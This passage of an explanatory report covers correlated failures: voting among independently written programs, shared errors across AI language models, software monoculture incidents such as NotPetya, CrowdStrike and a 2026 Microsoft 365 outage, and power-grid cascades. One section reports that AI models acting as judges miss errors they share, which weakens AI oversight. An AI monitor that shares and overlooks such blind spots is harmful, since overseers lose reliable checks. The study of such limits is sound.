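Most of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program. Its 10,469 failures account for 218 of the single-program average of 387, which is more than half. The other 47 programs average 173 failures. If the reconstruction is right, voting among those 47 would reduce the average only to between 120 and 140, depending on whether the bad program also had the shared fault. Voting is still valuable to an owner who cannot tell in advance which program will be very bad.

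The reconstruction also explains why voting cut failures by a factor of 19 for the students' programs but only three for the agents'. The students' programs failed together on more inputs than the agents' did, but on average only 3 of the 27 failed each time, so few groups of three contained two that were wrong. When the agents' programs failed together, usually more than a third of them failed at once.

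Both experiments used the same small program, and Ron and colleagues ran each combination of agent, model and language only once. Another specification could give a very different proportion of programs with a shared fault. This fault would have been fairly easy to find. It appears about once in 2,400 random inputs, so 200 tests would miss it 92 per cent of the time, but about 7,000 would catch it 95 per cent of the time. Even a tester who did not know the right answers would have found the fault before anyone relied on a vote, by running a faulty program beside one of the 27 that never failed and investigating every disagreement.

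## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

An organisation that relies on an AI model can check the model's answers using another copy of it, another company's product built on it, or a model from a different developer. These checks are less useful the more often they fail on the same questions as the original model.

### Copies, relatives and competitors

A copy of an AI model has the same internal parameters as the original, so it usually gives the same answer to the same question. The answers can still differ because language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, choose their words partly at random. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors had a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same model and 0.591 between answers from two different models. By the formula for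 the equivalent number of independent machines in a fleet, thirty answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates, and thirty answers from different models to about 1.65.

Many products are built on the same *foundation model*, a large AI model that a developer trains once and many companies then adapt, but the connection is not always visible. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared two of Meta's Llama models, one of which can also process images. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. The figure was 99.87 per cent for Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links the two. A customer who used one to check the other would have had almost no protection, and could not have known this from the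 suppliers' names.

Models from different developers have different parameters, but they often learn from much the same text. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish two reasons a model may get an input wrong. If the error comes from random choices made in training, training another model on the same data may fix it. But if the data contain no relevant examples, every model that learns from them is likely to fail. Competing developers' data overlap but are not identical, so their models probably share some of the resulting errors.

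### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim and colleagues measured the overlap using two public leaderboards, which rank language models by their scores on multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that two models both got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Counting all agreement would have been misleading, because two good models agree whenever both are right.

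| | Helm (Stanford) | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models picked wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |
| Increase if the models share a developer | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Increase if they share a base architecture | not measured | 7.6 points |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

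The last row is the most worrying for anyone who wants a reliable backup. On Helm, accuracy raises agreement between models far more than sharing a developer does, so a customer who picks the two most accurate models from different companies may still get two that make similar mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions, so their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

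κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. The more accurate models had higher scores. Goel and colleagues also took their models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, so this is not fully separate confirmation.

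In one study, nine models marked other models' answers. Each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. An AI system that supervises another will therefore tend to miss errors they share.

### Measurements on models of 2026

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model picked the better of two responses to a prompt, for 400 such pairs, and was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would be. When one was wrong, another was also wrong roughly 60 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a beta factor of about 0.6. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3 per cent of the time, barely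 better than a single model.

Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels in the answer key. When a label is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same error. Very accurate models make few real errors, so a small number of wrong labels can produce much of the correlation. If 5 per cent of the labels were wrong and the models otherwise erred independently, the correlation would also be about 0.56. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels and found it small, but they used weaker models, which were wrong more than a third of the time.

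The weaker models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. Their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. Adding five of them to a group of six leading models raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the enlarged group's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, less often than the three leading models alone. A weak model can be a poor backup even if its errors are more independent, because it makes so many of them.

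Adding a retrained copy of the same model to a panel of judges helps little. When two versions of an open-weight model differed only in the random seed used for training, their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and including the second version raised the equivalent number of judges by 0.11.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 75 per cent of the time would reach about 98 per cent by majority vote.

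### The dispute over the baseline

All these comparisons need a baseline for how much independent models would agree. Kim and colleagues assume that when a model is wrong, it picks at random among the wrong options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) rejects this kind of baseline because models favour options in certain positions, such as the first on the list. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others.

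Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make a more general objection. Nikhil Garg is also an author of the study by Kim and colleagues, so this is partly a criticism of his own earlier work. Some questions are harder than others, and as Eckhardt and Lee proved for separately written programs, this is enough to make failures coincide more often than independence predicts. Jo and colleagues allowed for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives the probability that model j gets question i right as

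P(correct) = σ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ converts the total into a probability. The paper then measured the correlation between models' errors that this formula did not explain. On both leaderboards, the remaining correlation was much smaller than in the earlier studies, and for some pairs of models it was slightly negative.

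The result also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models hardly seemed correlated, because the method treated every question they tended to miss as a hard question. Once the researchers added models from other companies, some of which got those questions right, the similarity among OpenAI's models became visible. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

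Jo and colleagues still see some evidence of monoculture in the Hugging Face data, where models clustered by developer and model family. They think the Helm data cannot settle the question, because its models may be too similar for the analysis to detect what they share.

The reason two models make the same mistakes may not matter to someone who needs one as a backup for the other. Suppose two diagnostic models are each wrong on 10 per cent of a hospital's cases, and both are wrong on 6 per cent. The second model then fails on 60 per cent of the cases the first gets wrong, whether the cause is hard cases or similar training.

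This reply is correct as long as the hospital's mix of cases stays the same. If the mix changes, the cause matters, because a year with more hard cases will bring more joint failures. The cause also affects the remedy. A model trained on different data or an experienced doctor may catch an error that comes from a gap in the models' shared training data, but neither will catch one that comes from a scan too blurred for anyone to read.

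The evidence on difficulty is mixed. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. Hossain and colleagues used the open-weight models to estimate each item's difficulty. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation among leading models on one dataset (0.465 before, 0.467 after) and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. However, items that are hard for weak models may not be hard for strong ones, a problem Jo and colleagues describe.

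The reply also exposes a weakness in the best-known figures. The 60 per cent agreement on Helm covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both were wrong. Two models could give the same wrong answer every time both are wrong, but rarely be wrong on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure better suited to judging a backup. It takes all the trials in which at least one model is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Its four example pairs range from 0.02 to 0.47, so an average across all models is a poor guide to any particular pair.

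### Why each user may choose the same algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can do harm without any sudden failure. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared algorithm. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

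If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second takes the next name on the same list and inherits its mistakes, whereas making its own ranking would add a second opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem holds under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must on average be better than the second candidate on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival has a less accurate ranking, since the rival then leaves better people behind. Under these conditions, there is always some algorithm, more accurate than the firms' own rankings, that each firm gains by adopting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither used it.

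Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm's ranking does so 60 per cent. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire under the Mallows model, a standard formula in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

| | Other firm ranks for itself | Other firm uses the algorithm |
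|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks for itself | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and each gets 1.236 instead of 1.241. Each firm's decision lowers the other's result by more than it raises its own. An owner choosing an AI model has a similar incentive, because the owner benefits from using the most accurate model, while everyone who depends on the group bears the added risk of a joint failure.

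The loss in this example is under half of one per cent. It occurs only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3 and 60.5 per cent of the time. If the algorithm is more accurate than that, both firms gain from sharing it. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. In one, the shared algorithm lowers the total value of the hires by about 4 per cent, and in another, with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The effect disappears under one common ranking model. Kleinberg and Raghavan can construct cases in which hiring does more harm than good, but only by including candidates who cost more than they contribute.

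### The defence of monoculture

Raghavan has since concluded, with Hedden, that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026). Their main example is again hiring, where critics fear that one algorithm could shut the same person out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan answer that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one however many algorithms firms use. They add that a candidate whom one firm narrowly rejects may be first on the next firm's list.

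They add that the alternative is less diverse than it seems, because separate algorithms learn from overlapping data and human recruiters share prejudices. Competition should also limit the damage, since a firm will profit from hiring good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. They cite a proof that when firms can choose their own methods, the total value of their hires is at least half the best achievable total. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a bound for a similar market and also concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

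They argue that a single algorithm can include the diversity of many by averaging their estimates. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, they compared firms that each had a separate estimate of every candidate, firms that shared one estimate, and firms that all used the average of the separate estimates. The shared average produced the best hires, the separate estimates came a close second, and the single estimate was further behind.

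Hedden and Raghavan concede more to the objection that monoculture discourages exploration. They simulated people repeatedly choosing between two options of unknown quality, always picking the one with the better record so far. If the better option starts with a run of bad luck, people abandon it and never learn that it was better. This happened more often when everyone shared one record than when separate groups kept their own, because at least one group was likely to stay with the better option.

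These arguments are persuasive for hiring but apply poorly to common-mode failure. If the number of jobs is fixed, one applicant's rejection leaves a place for another, but if every hospital's model misses the same tumour, no other patient gains a diagnosis. Even in hiring, the arguments depend on what is scarce. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With random rankings, fewer than 1 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere, but when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unqualified, so the models' shared errors explain only part of the gap.

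Competition protects less against rare failures than against frequent ones. A firm can profit every year by hiring candidates whom other firms' models overlook, but a firm that pays for a different model to avoid a failure that happens once in twenty years may seem to be wasting money in the other nineteen. An algorithm that averages many others corrects their separate errors, but it is still a single program, so a bug in the averaging step, or an attack on it, affects every user.

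### Do people pick up the models' errors?

Human judgement is a useful check on AI models only if people do not make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested this with questions from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. He gave 568 settled questions to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. He concludes that the three work as a single oracle with some noise.

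That conclusion goes too far, because Spiro's definition of error creates a correlation by itself. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters choose their probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, on questions that come out "yes" half the time. Their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86, even though their forecasts were unrelated. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

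To see whether such biases had spread to people, Spiro examined human forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, with a correlation of 0.20, but they also moved towards the truth as news came in. After he allowed for that, the remaining movement towards the models was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

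The test could easily have missed a real effect. Spiro calculated that it had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence as large as the one he estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any model's, so they had little reason to copy the models. People who know less about a subject may rely on the models more.

People may also influence the models. Before ChatGPT, people were most overconfident on largely the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. Five topics are too few to establish this, but if he is right, a person can share a model's mistakes without ever having used it.

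## What happens when most computers run the same software?

The word *monoculture* comes from farming, and critics of uniform software often compare such software to the American corn crop of 1970. Hybrid corn seed comes from crossing two lines, and the plants that bear the seed must not pollinate themselves. Workers used to prevent this by pulling off the tassels, which make the pollen. In the early 1960s, seed companies began to save that labour by using plants that made no pollen because of a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. Plants inherit this trait from their mother, and by 1970 an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of American corn had it.

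Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, was a minor problem in the United States until a new strain appeared that was especially damaging to these plants. In 1970 it destroyed 15 per cent of the crop, at a cost of $1 billion, according to *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017). *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) puts the loss at about 16 per cent. These two scholarly reviews nearly agree, and are probably closer to the true figure than the 25 per cent that is sometimes quoted. On their figures, the vulnerable plants lost a little under a fifth of their yield on average. A single cause that exploits a weakness can destroy at most the share of a population that has the weakness, and the actual loss can be far smaller.

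The corn was diverse in most other ways. In the spring of 1970, the plant pathologist Art Hooker pointed out that seed companies used many different inbred lines, according to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*. But most varieties shared the coupling factor, their type of cytoplasm, so planting several might not spread the risk, though a farmer could easily have thought it did. Researchers in Wisconsin had already isolated this factor while studying a related disease, yellow leaf blight. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) reports that when they planted lines that were genetically identical except for the cytoplasm, only those with the Texas type were susceptible.

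The epidemic lasted only one year. Seed companies recovered by going back to an older method that people still knew how to use, growing plants that workers had to detassel by hand. North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* explains that the resulting hybrids did not perform as well but resisted the disease.

### The argument of *CyberInsecurity*

In September 2003, seven security specialists applied the farming comparison to Microsoft Windows. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) begin with advanced countries' dependence on computers, whose vulnerabilities they think are growing faster than the computing infrastructure. Nearly all end users' computers run the same operating system, so nearly all share its flaws. They are also networked, so an attack that works on one can reach the others. A single attack could therefore disable most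 of the world's computers at about the same time.

*CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, a 2003 report by Dan Geer and colleagues, warned that most computers were vulnerable to the same viruses and worms because they ran Microsoft's operating systems. The digital rights group EDRi quotes its conclusion that the only way to stop this is to avoid monoculture in operating systems. Geer and his colleagues did not expect the market to do this by itself, and recommended government intervention. One of their proposals was to force Microsoft to make its Office programs available for Linux, a rival operating system, according to *Monopolies and security*. A trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors published the report. Geer's employer, the security firm @stake, fired him, saying that he had not obtained its approval.

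The claim that there is only one remedy is the weakest step in the argument. Patches and firewalls can also stop an attack from reaching every machine, although the owner has to keep them up to date. *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (Geer, 2003) compares this upkeep to the increasing amounts of energy and fertiliser that uniform crops need.

Defenders of uniformity reply that each additional operating system needs patching, that attackers can target several systems, and that one well-maintained product may be safer than several poor ones. A simple calculation shows when they are right. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers, and each operating system has a 10 per cent chance per year of an attack that disables every machine running it. The company can use one system throughout or split its computers equally between two, with attacks on each occurring independently. The last column assumes that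 the staff maintain two systems badly enough to double the risk to each.

| | One system | Two systems | Two systems, badly maintained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average machines disabled per year | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Chance of losing some machines | 10% | 19% | 36% |
| Chance of losing all machines in one year | 10% | 1% | 4% |

Using two systems instead of one does not reduce the average loss, and it nearly doubles the chance of losing something. But it greatly reduces the chance of losing everything, even if maintenance suffers. Each of the two systems would have to be about three times as vulnerable as the single one before total loss became equally likely. So a second system suits a hospital that needs half of its computers to keep working. It is a bad choice for a company that mainly fears the theft of a secret stored on every machine, because a thief would need to break into only one of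 the systems.

The calculation assumes that the two systems share no weaknesses. But products from different companies may contain the same component, and in the experiments with separately written programs, even isolated teams made some of the same mistakes.

### NotPetya, June 2017

On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It arrived through M.E.Doc, a program that many Ukrainian firms used to file their taxes. According to the security company ESET, hackers had broken into the developer's network and, starting in April, inserted a back door into the program's updates. Customers who promptly installed the updates, which is normally good practice, gave the attackers access to their computers.

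Inside a company's network, NotPetya spread in two ways. One used a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had patched in March. The other collected passwords from the memory of an infected machine and used them to log on to other machines, including patched ones. Testing the tax program's updates would probably not have helped, because the program still worked normally.

The malware then encrypted the disks and displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not bring the data back. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that the malware took down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. He also reported a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage.

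Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairman of the shipping company Maersk, told an audience at Davos in January 2018 that the company had spent ten days reinstalling 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs after the NotPetya attack. Greenberg describes how redundancy failed at Maersk, which had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that keep track of who may log on to a network. They copied their data to one another, so the company could lose any one of them without harm, but it had not planned for losing them all. NotPetya wiped every one except a server in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack. Maersk rebuilt its network from that server's copy.

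### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, which runs so deep inside Windows that an error in it can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a small data file describing suspicious behaviour for Falcon to detect. According to CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published that August, the file made Falcon check 21 values when the program had only 20. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first, it read past the memory set aside for the list, and Windows crashed.

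The mismatch had been there since February. Testers missed it because their files and the earlier releases accepted any value in the twenty-first position, so Falcon never had to read that value. Another program was meant to reject faulty files, but it also assumed there would be 21 values.

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update file after 78 minutes. By then the file had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, which was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The crashed machines included those at airlines, banks and hospitals. The share of machines with a common weakness is therefore a poor guide to the harm if it ignores what the machines do.

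Many of the computers crashed every time they started, so they could not download the corrected file. Staff had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the bad file, often one machine at a time. Machines with encrypted disks also needed a recovery key. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were back online.

Macs and Linux machines were unaffected, as were Windows computers that were switched off during the 78 minutes. Some customers had stayed a version or two behind so that others would run into new bugs first. That did not protect them, because the setting applied only to the Falcon program, while the data files went to everyone.

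### Microsoft 365, November 2026

The largest of the six outages in November 2026 began with a fix Microsoft made in July to the software on the gateway servers that connect users to its email and office services. The fix had a defect that could make too many tasks queue for one shared resource, a problem called lock contention, until the server stopped responding. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna's explanation that the company released the change gradually over several weeks, and that it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. He said load tests had missed the defect because they used different traffic and weaker machines, while the contention was worse on newer machines with more processor cores.

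Three conditions exposed the defect. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams, the chat and meeting service, switch to a gateway that also served Exchange Online, the email service. Nearly 14 per cent of that gateway's capacity was out of service for maintenance. About 15 hours later, North American traffic reached its daily peak. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) concludes that this combination was within normal limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect.

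When servers stopped responding, the traffic system sent their users to the remaining ones, which made those more likely to fail. In less than two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive. Lamanna first gave the 80 per cent figure for the whole gateway, but the final report gives it for North America. If four in five servers stop and the traffic stays the same, each remaining server receives five times its usual load.

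Barriers between regions should have contained the failure, but they did not because of what Lamanna called "a separate issue", which he did not explain, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* explains that once North American capacity ran out, the system sent traffic to other regions and the disruption spread with it. The outage was therefore a cascade through servers that shared a defect. Rerouting carried the trigger from one server to the next, but the first servers would not have failed if they had been running different code.

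The repair was slow for several reasons. Microsoft's rollback tools work best on recent changes, and this one was months old. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the patch, restart it again and return it to use. They worked on large groups of servers at a time, sometimes more than half a region, but waiting traffic overloaded some servers as soon as they returned, and they failed again. The engineers also exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats in Teams, which was itself affected by the outage. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes.

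Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered before Exchange Online because they could move to another gateway. Microsoft keeps two gateway systems with different designs for this purpose, but Exchange Online can use only one of them. This supports the case for diversity. However, the ability to switch gateways had also put the extra Teams traffic on Exchange Online's gateway that morning, which shows how a backup that takes on another system's load can pass on the conditions for failure.

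IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage affected hundreds of British hospitals, surgeries and community health services. Some cancelled operations, and some staff used paper records. An outside estimate put the losses at about $7 billion. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that some British police forces had trouble with email and online reporting, and told people with urgent concerns to telephone. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages.

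The three cases support Geer and colleagues' argument about shared weaknesses but suggest they looked for them in too few places. NotPetya exploited a flaw in Windows, but it entered through a tax program. CrowdStrike's bad file affected only computers with one security product, and the Microsoft 365 defect was not in standard Windows. An inventory of operating systems would not have revealed most of these weaknesses, much as a list of corn varieties would not have shown that many of them shared the same cytoplasm.

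### Accidents and attacks

CrowdStrike's mismatch was harmless for nearly five months, and Microsoft's defect for more than three, because the conditions that would trigger them had not occurred. An attacker can shorten such a wait by creating the conditions. Suppose an outage needs three unrelated conditions, each present on one day in twenty. All three coincide by chance about once in 22 years. If an attacker can create one of them, the other two coincide about once in 13 months. An attacker who can create all three can cause the outage on any day.

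The NotPetya attackers had access to M.E.Doc's customers for more than two months before they struck on the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day. They may have chosen the date because fewer staff work on a holiday.

Diversity also protects less well against attackers who can wait. In the example of the company with two operating systems, if each system has a 10 per cent chance per year of an accidental failure that lasts one day, and the failures are independent, both will be down on the same day about once in 36,500 years. If an attacker instead has a 10 per cent chance per year of finding a usable flaw in each system, and a flaw stays secret for five years, then after five years of searching the attacker has a 41 per cent chance of holding a flaw in a given system. The chance of holding flaws in both, and so being able to use them together, is 17 per cent. Diversity still helps, but far less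 than it does against accidents.

Attackers face constraints too. A supplier may fix a flaw before attackers use it, and using it shows defenders what to fix. An attack on widely shared software is also hard to confine. The American and British governments attributed the NotPetya malware to the Russian military, yet it also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft.

Brett Goldstein, a Vanderbilt University professor who once led a Pentagon technology unit, expects attackers to imitate the accidents of November 2026. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Vet Who Predicted Outage Chaos Issues Darker Warning* quotes him arguing that complexity used to give large systems some protection, because too few people understood them well enough to find the one flaw that mattered. AI can now search much more of the code. Goldstein adds that defenders can use the same tools to find and repair the flaws first.

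In a software monoculture, one newly discovered flaw can expose every copy to attack, and one patch can protect them all. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on how many flaws the software has. Defenders who search thoroughly may find them all if there are only a few, but if there are thousands, an attacker needs only one that the defenders missed. Similar AI models tend to make the same mistakes, so they might also tend to find the same flaws, which would favour whichever side searches first.

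Finding a flaw also protects nobody until the fix is installed, which may give attackers an advantage. In an internal memo, Jason Henderson, who runs the core of Microsoft 365, wrote that one urgent fix had taken five to six days to reach all of the company's systems worldwide. He now aims to go from detecting a security flaw to safely deploying the fix everywhere within an hour. That would leave attackers much less time, but also leave Microsoft less time to notice a faulty fix. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its bad file, by which time millions of computers had crashed.

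## What do blackouts show about automatic systems that respond alike?

Electricity grids contain thousands of automatic devices that can disconnect equipment within a fraction of a second. The devices have many owners, but they often have similar settings, and they all respond to the same network. After a large blackout, official investigators usually publish which devices acted, when, and how much power each group removed. These details make it possible to separate failures that happened together from those caused by earlier failures.

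### How a grid keeps frequency and voltage within limits

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce as much as customers use from moment to moment. In a conventional station, a heavy rotor spins in step with the grid's alternating current, which completes 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. If a station stops, customers draw more energy than the remaining stations produce. The spinning rotors lose energy making up the difference, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If many customers disconnect instead, the rotors speed up and the frequency rises.

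The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) enforces reliability standards for the continent's grids. Its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) describes what usually happens when a grid loses generation and its frequency falls. Other generators automatically raise their output, which stops the fall, and the operator then brings in reserves to return the frequency to normal. If the loss is too large for that, automatic devices cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest (load shedding).

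Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, is more local. It depends on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines supply it, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry little power. Operators control voltage with generators, with coils called shunt reactors that absorb reactive power, and with capacitors that supply it. Engineers express voltage as a multiple of its normal value, so 1.1 "per unit" is 10 per cent above normal.

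A short circuit can melt a line, and too high a voltage can destroy insulation. Protective devices disconnect, or trip, equipment before it is damaged, because reconnecting a transformer is much quicker than replacing one. But tripping one piece of equipment shifts its load to others. A tripped line's current moves to neighbouring lines, and other generators have to supply a tripped generator's customers. A setting that protects one piece of equipment well may therefore endanger the grid when thousands of devices share it.

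### The simplest model of a cascade

Suppose each failure causes λ (lambda) further failures on average. One initial failure then causes λ failures in the next round, λ² in the round after that, and so on. If λ is below 1, the average total is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1−λ)

With λ at 0.9, one failure leads to 10 in total, so a shared cause that trips 100 devices at once leads to about 1,000 failures. If λ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and on average the cascade grows until something stops it or no working equipment remains.

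The averages don't show how much more likely a large cascade is when many devices fail at once. Suppose the number of further failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution with an average, λ, of 0.9. About 41 per cent of single failures then cause no others, and about one in 100,000 grows to 1,000 or more. But if a common-mode failure makes 100 devices fail at once, the chance that the total reaches 1,000 is more than 40 per cent, even though λ is still 0.9.

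In a real grid, λ tends to rise during a cascade because each loss leaves less spare capacity. It also depends on how similar the generators' settings are. If 50 generators trip at voltages spread over a wide range, a small rise in voltage will disconnect only a few of them, but it may disconnect most of them if they all trip at nearly the same voltage. Similar settings can therefore start a cascade and make it grow faster.

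### The alarm failure of August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 was mostly a cascade. It began a few minutes after 4 p.m. Eastern time and affected an area in eight US states and Ontario with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, according to the official investigation's *Interim Report* (2003).

The trouble started at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, where the alarm software failed at about 2:14 p.m. The operators did not notice, because a failed alarm system looks much like a grid with no problems. BTW Media, drawing on the official chronology, reports that a tree first took out a major line at 3:05:41 p.m. and that the grid was within its operating limits shortly before. Over the next hour, more lines failed, the voltage fell, and power shifted to the remaining lines. The loss of one of these, the Sammis-Star line, closed a path into northern Ohio and triggered the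 uncontrollable phase of the blackout, according to Shepard (2003) in *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*.

The alarm failure tripped no equipment, but it removed warnings from everyone in the control room at once, which delayed the people who could have stopped the cascade. FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area, according to the final report as described in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. In the model, operators who see a problem in time can lower λ by shedding load, but these operators did not understand how badly their system was deteriorating.

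NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the Northeast blackout to the decisions and inaction of the people and organisations involved. It does not count the failure of the alarm software, or a tree touching a line, as a cause. This is partly a judgement about responsibility, and engineers still need to know why one fault could remove so many warnings. But NERC's emphasis on management also helps them find coupling factors. A utility that neglects tree-trimming can give several lines the same weakness by leaving them all too close to trees. When one line fails, others carry more current, heat up and sag, which makes another tree contact more likely.

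### Solar plants and data centres that disconnected together

The Blue Cut fire in southern California led to a failure much closer to a pure common-mode failure. On 16 August 2016, the wildfire caused 15 short circuits on high-voltage lines. Protective devices cleared the one at 11:45 a.m. in about 42 milliseconds, as they should. Although the fault had not cut any solar plant off from the grid, solar output fell by 1,178 MW.

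The solar plants' inverters, which convert direct current from the panels into alternating current, had responded to the disturbance. NERC traced about 700 MW of the loss to a false frequency reading. The short circuit briefly distorted the grid's voltage wave, and inverters of one particular model calculated a frequency below 57 hertz, although the real frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. They were set to trip within 10 milliseconds of such a reading and stay off for about five minutes.

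About another 450 MW stopped because the voltage fell below 0.9 per unit, the level at which most installed inverters paused. The paused inverters took about two minutes to return to full output. A further 100 MW tripped for reasons the manufacturers had not yet established.

Many manufacturers set their inverters to trip at 57 hertz because they misread a table in NERC's reliability standard. The table listed "instantaneous trip" at that frequency, and they thought this was a requirement, but the standard only permitted it. The ambiguous table was therefore a coupling factor among plants with different owners. Having several types of inverter did not prevent the loss either, because the same short circuit caused both the false reading and the low voltage. Some of Knight and Leveson's student programs likewise failed on the same input because of different mistakes.

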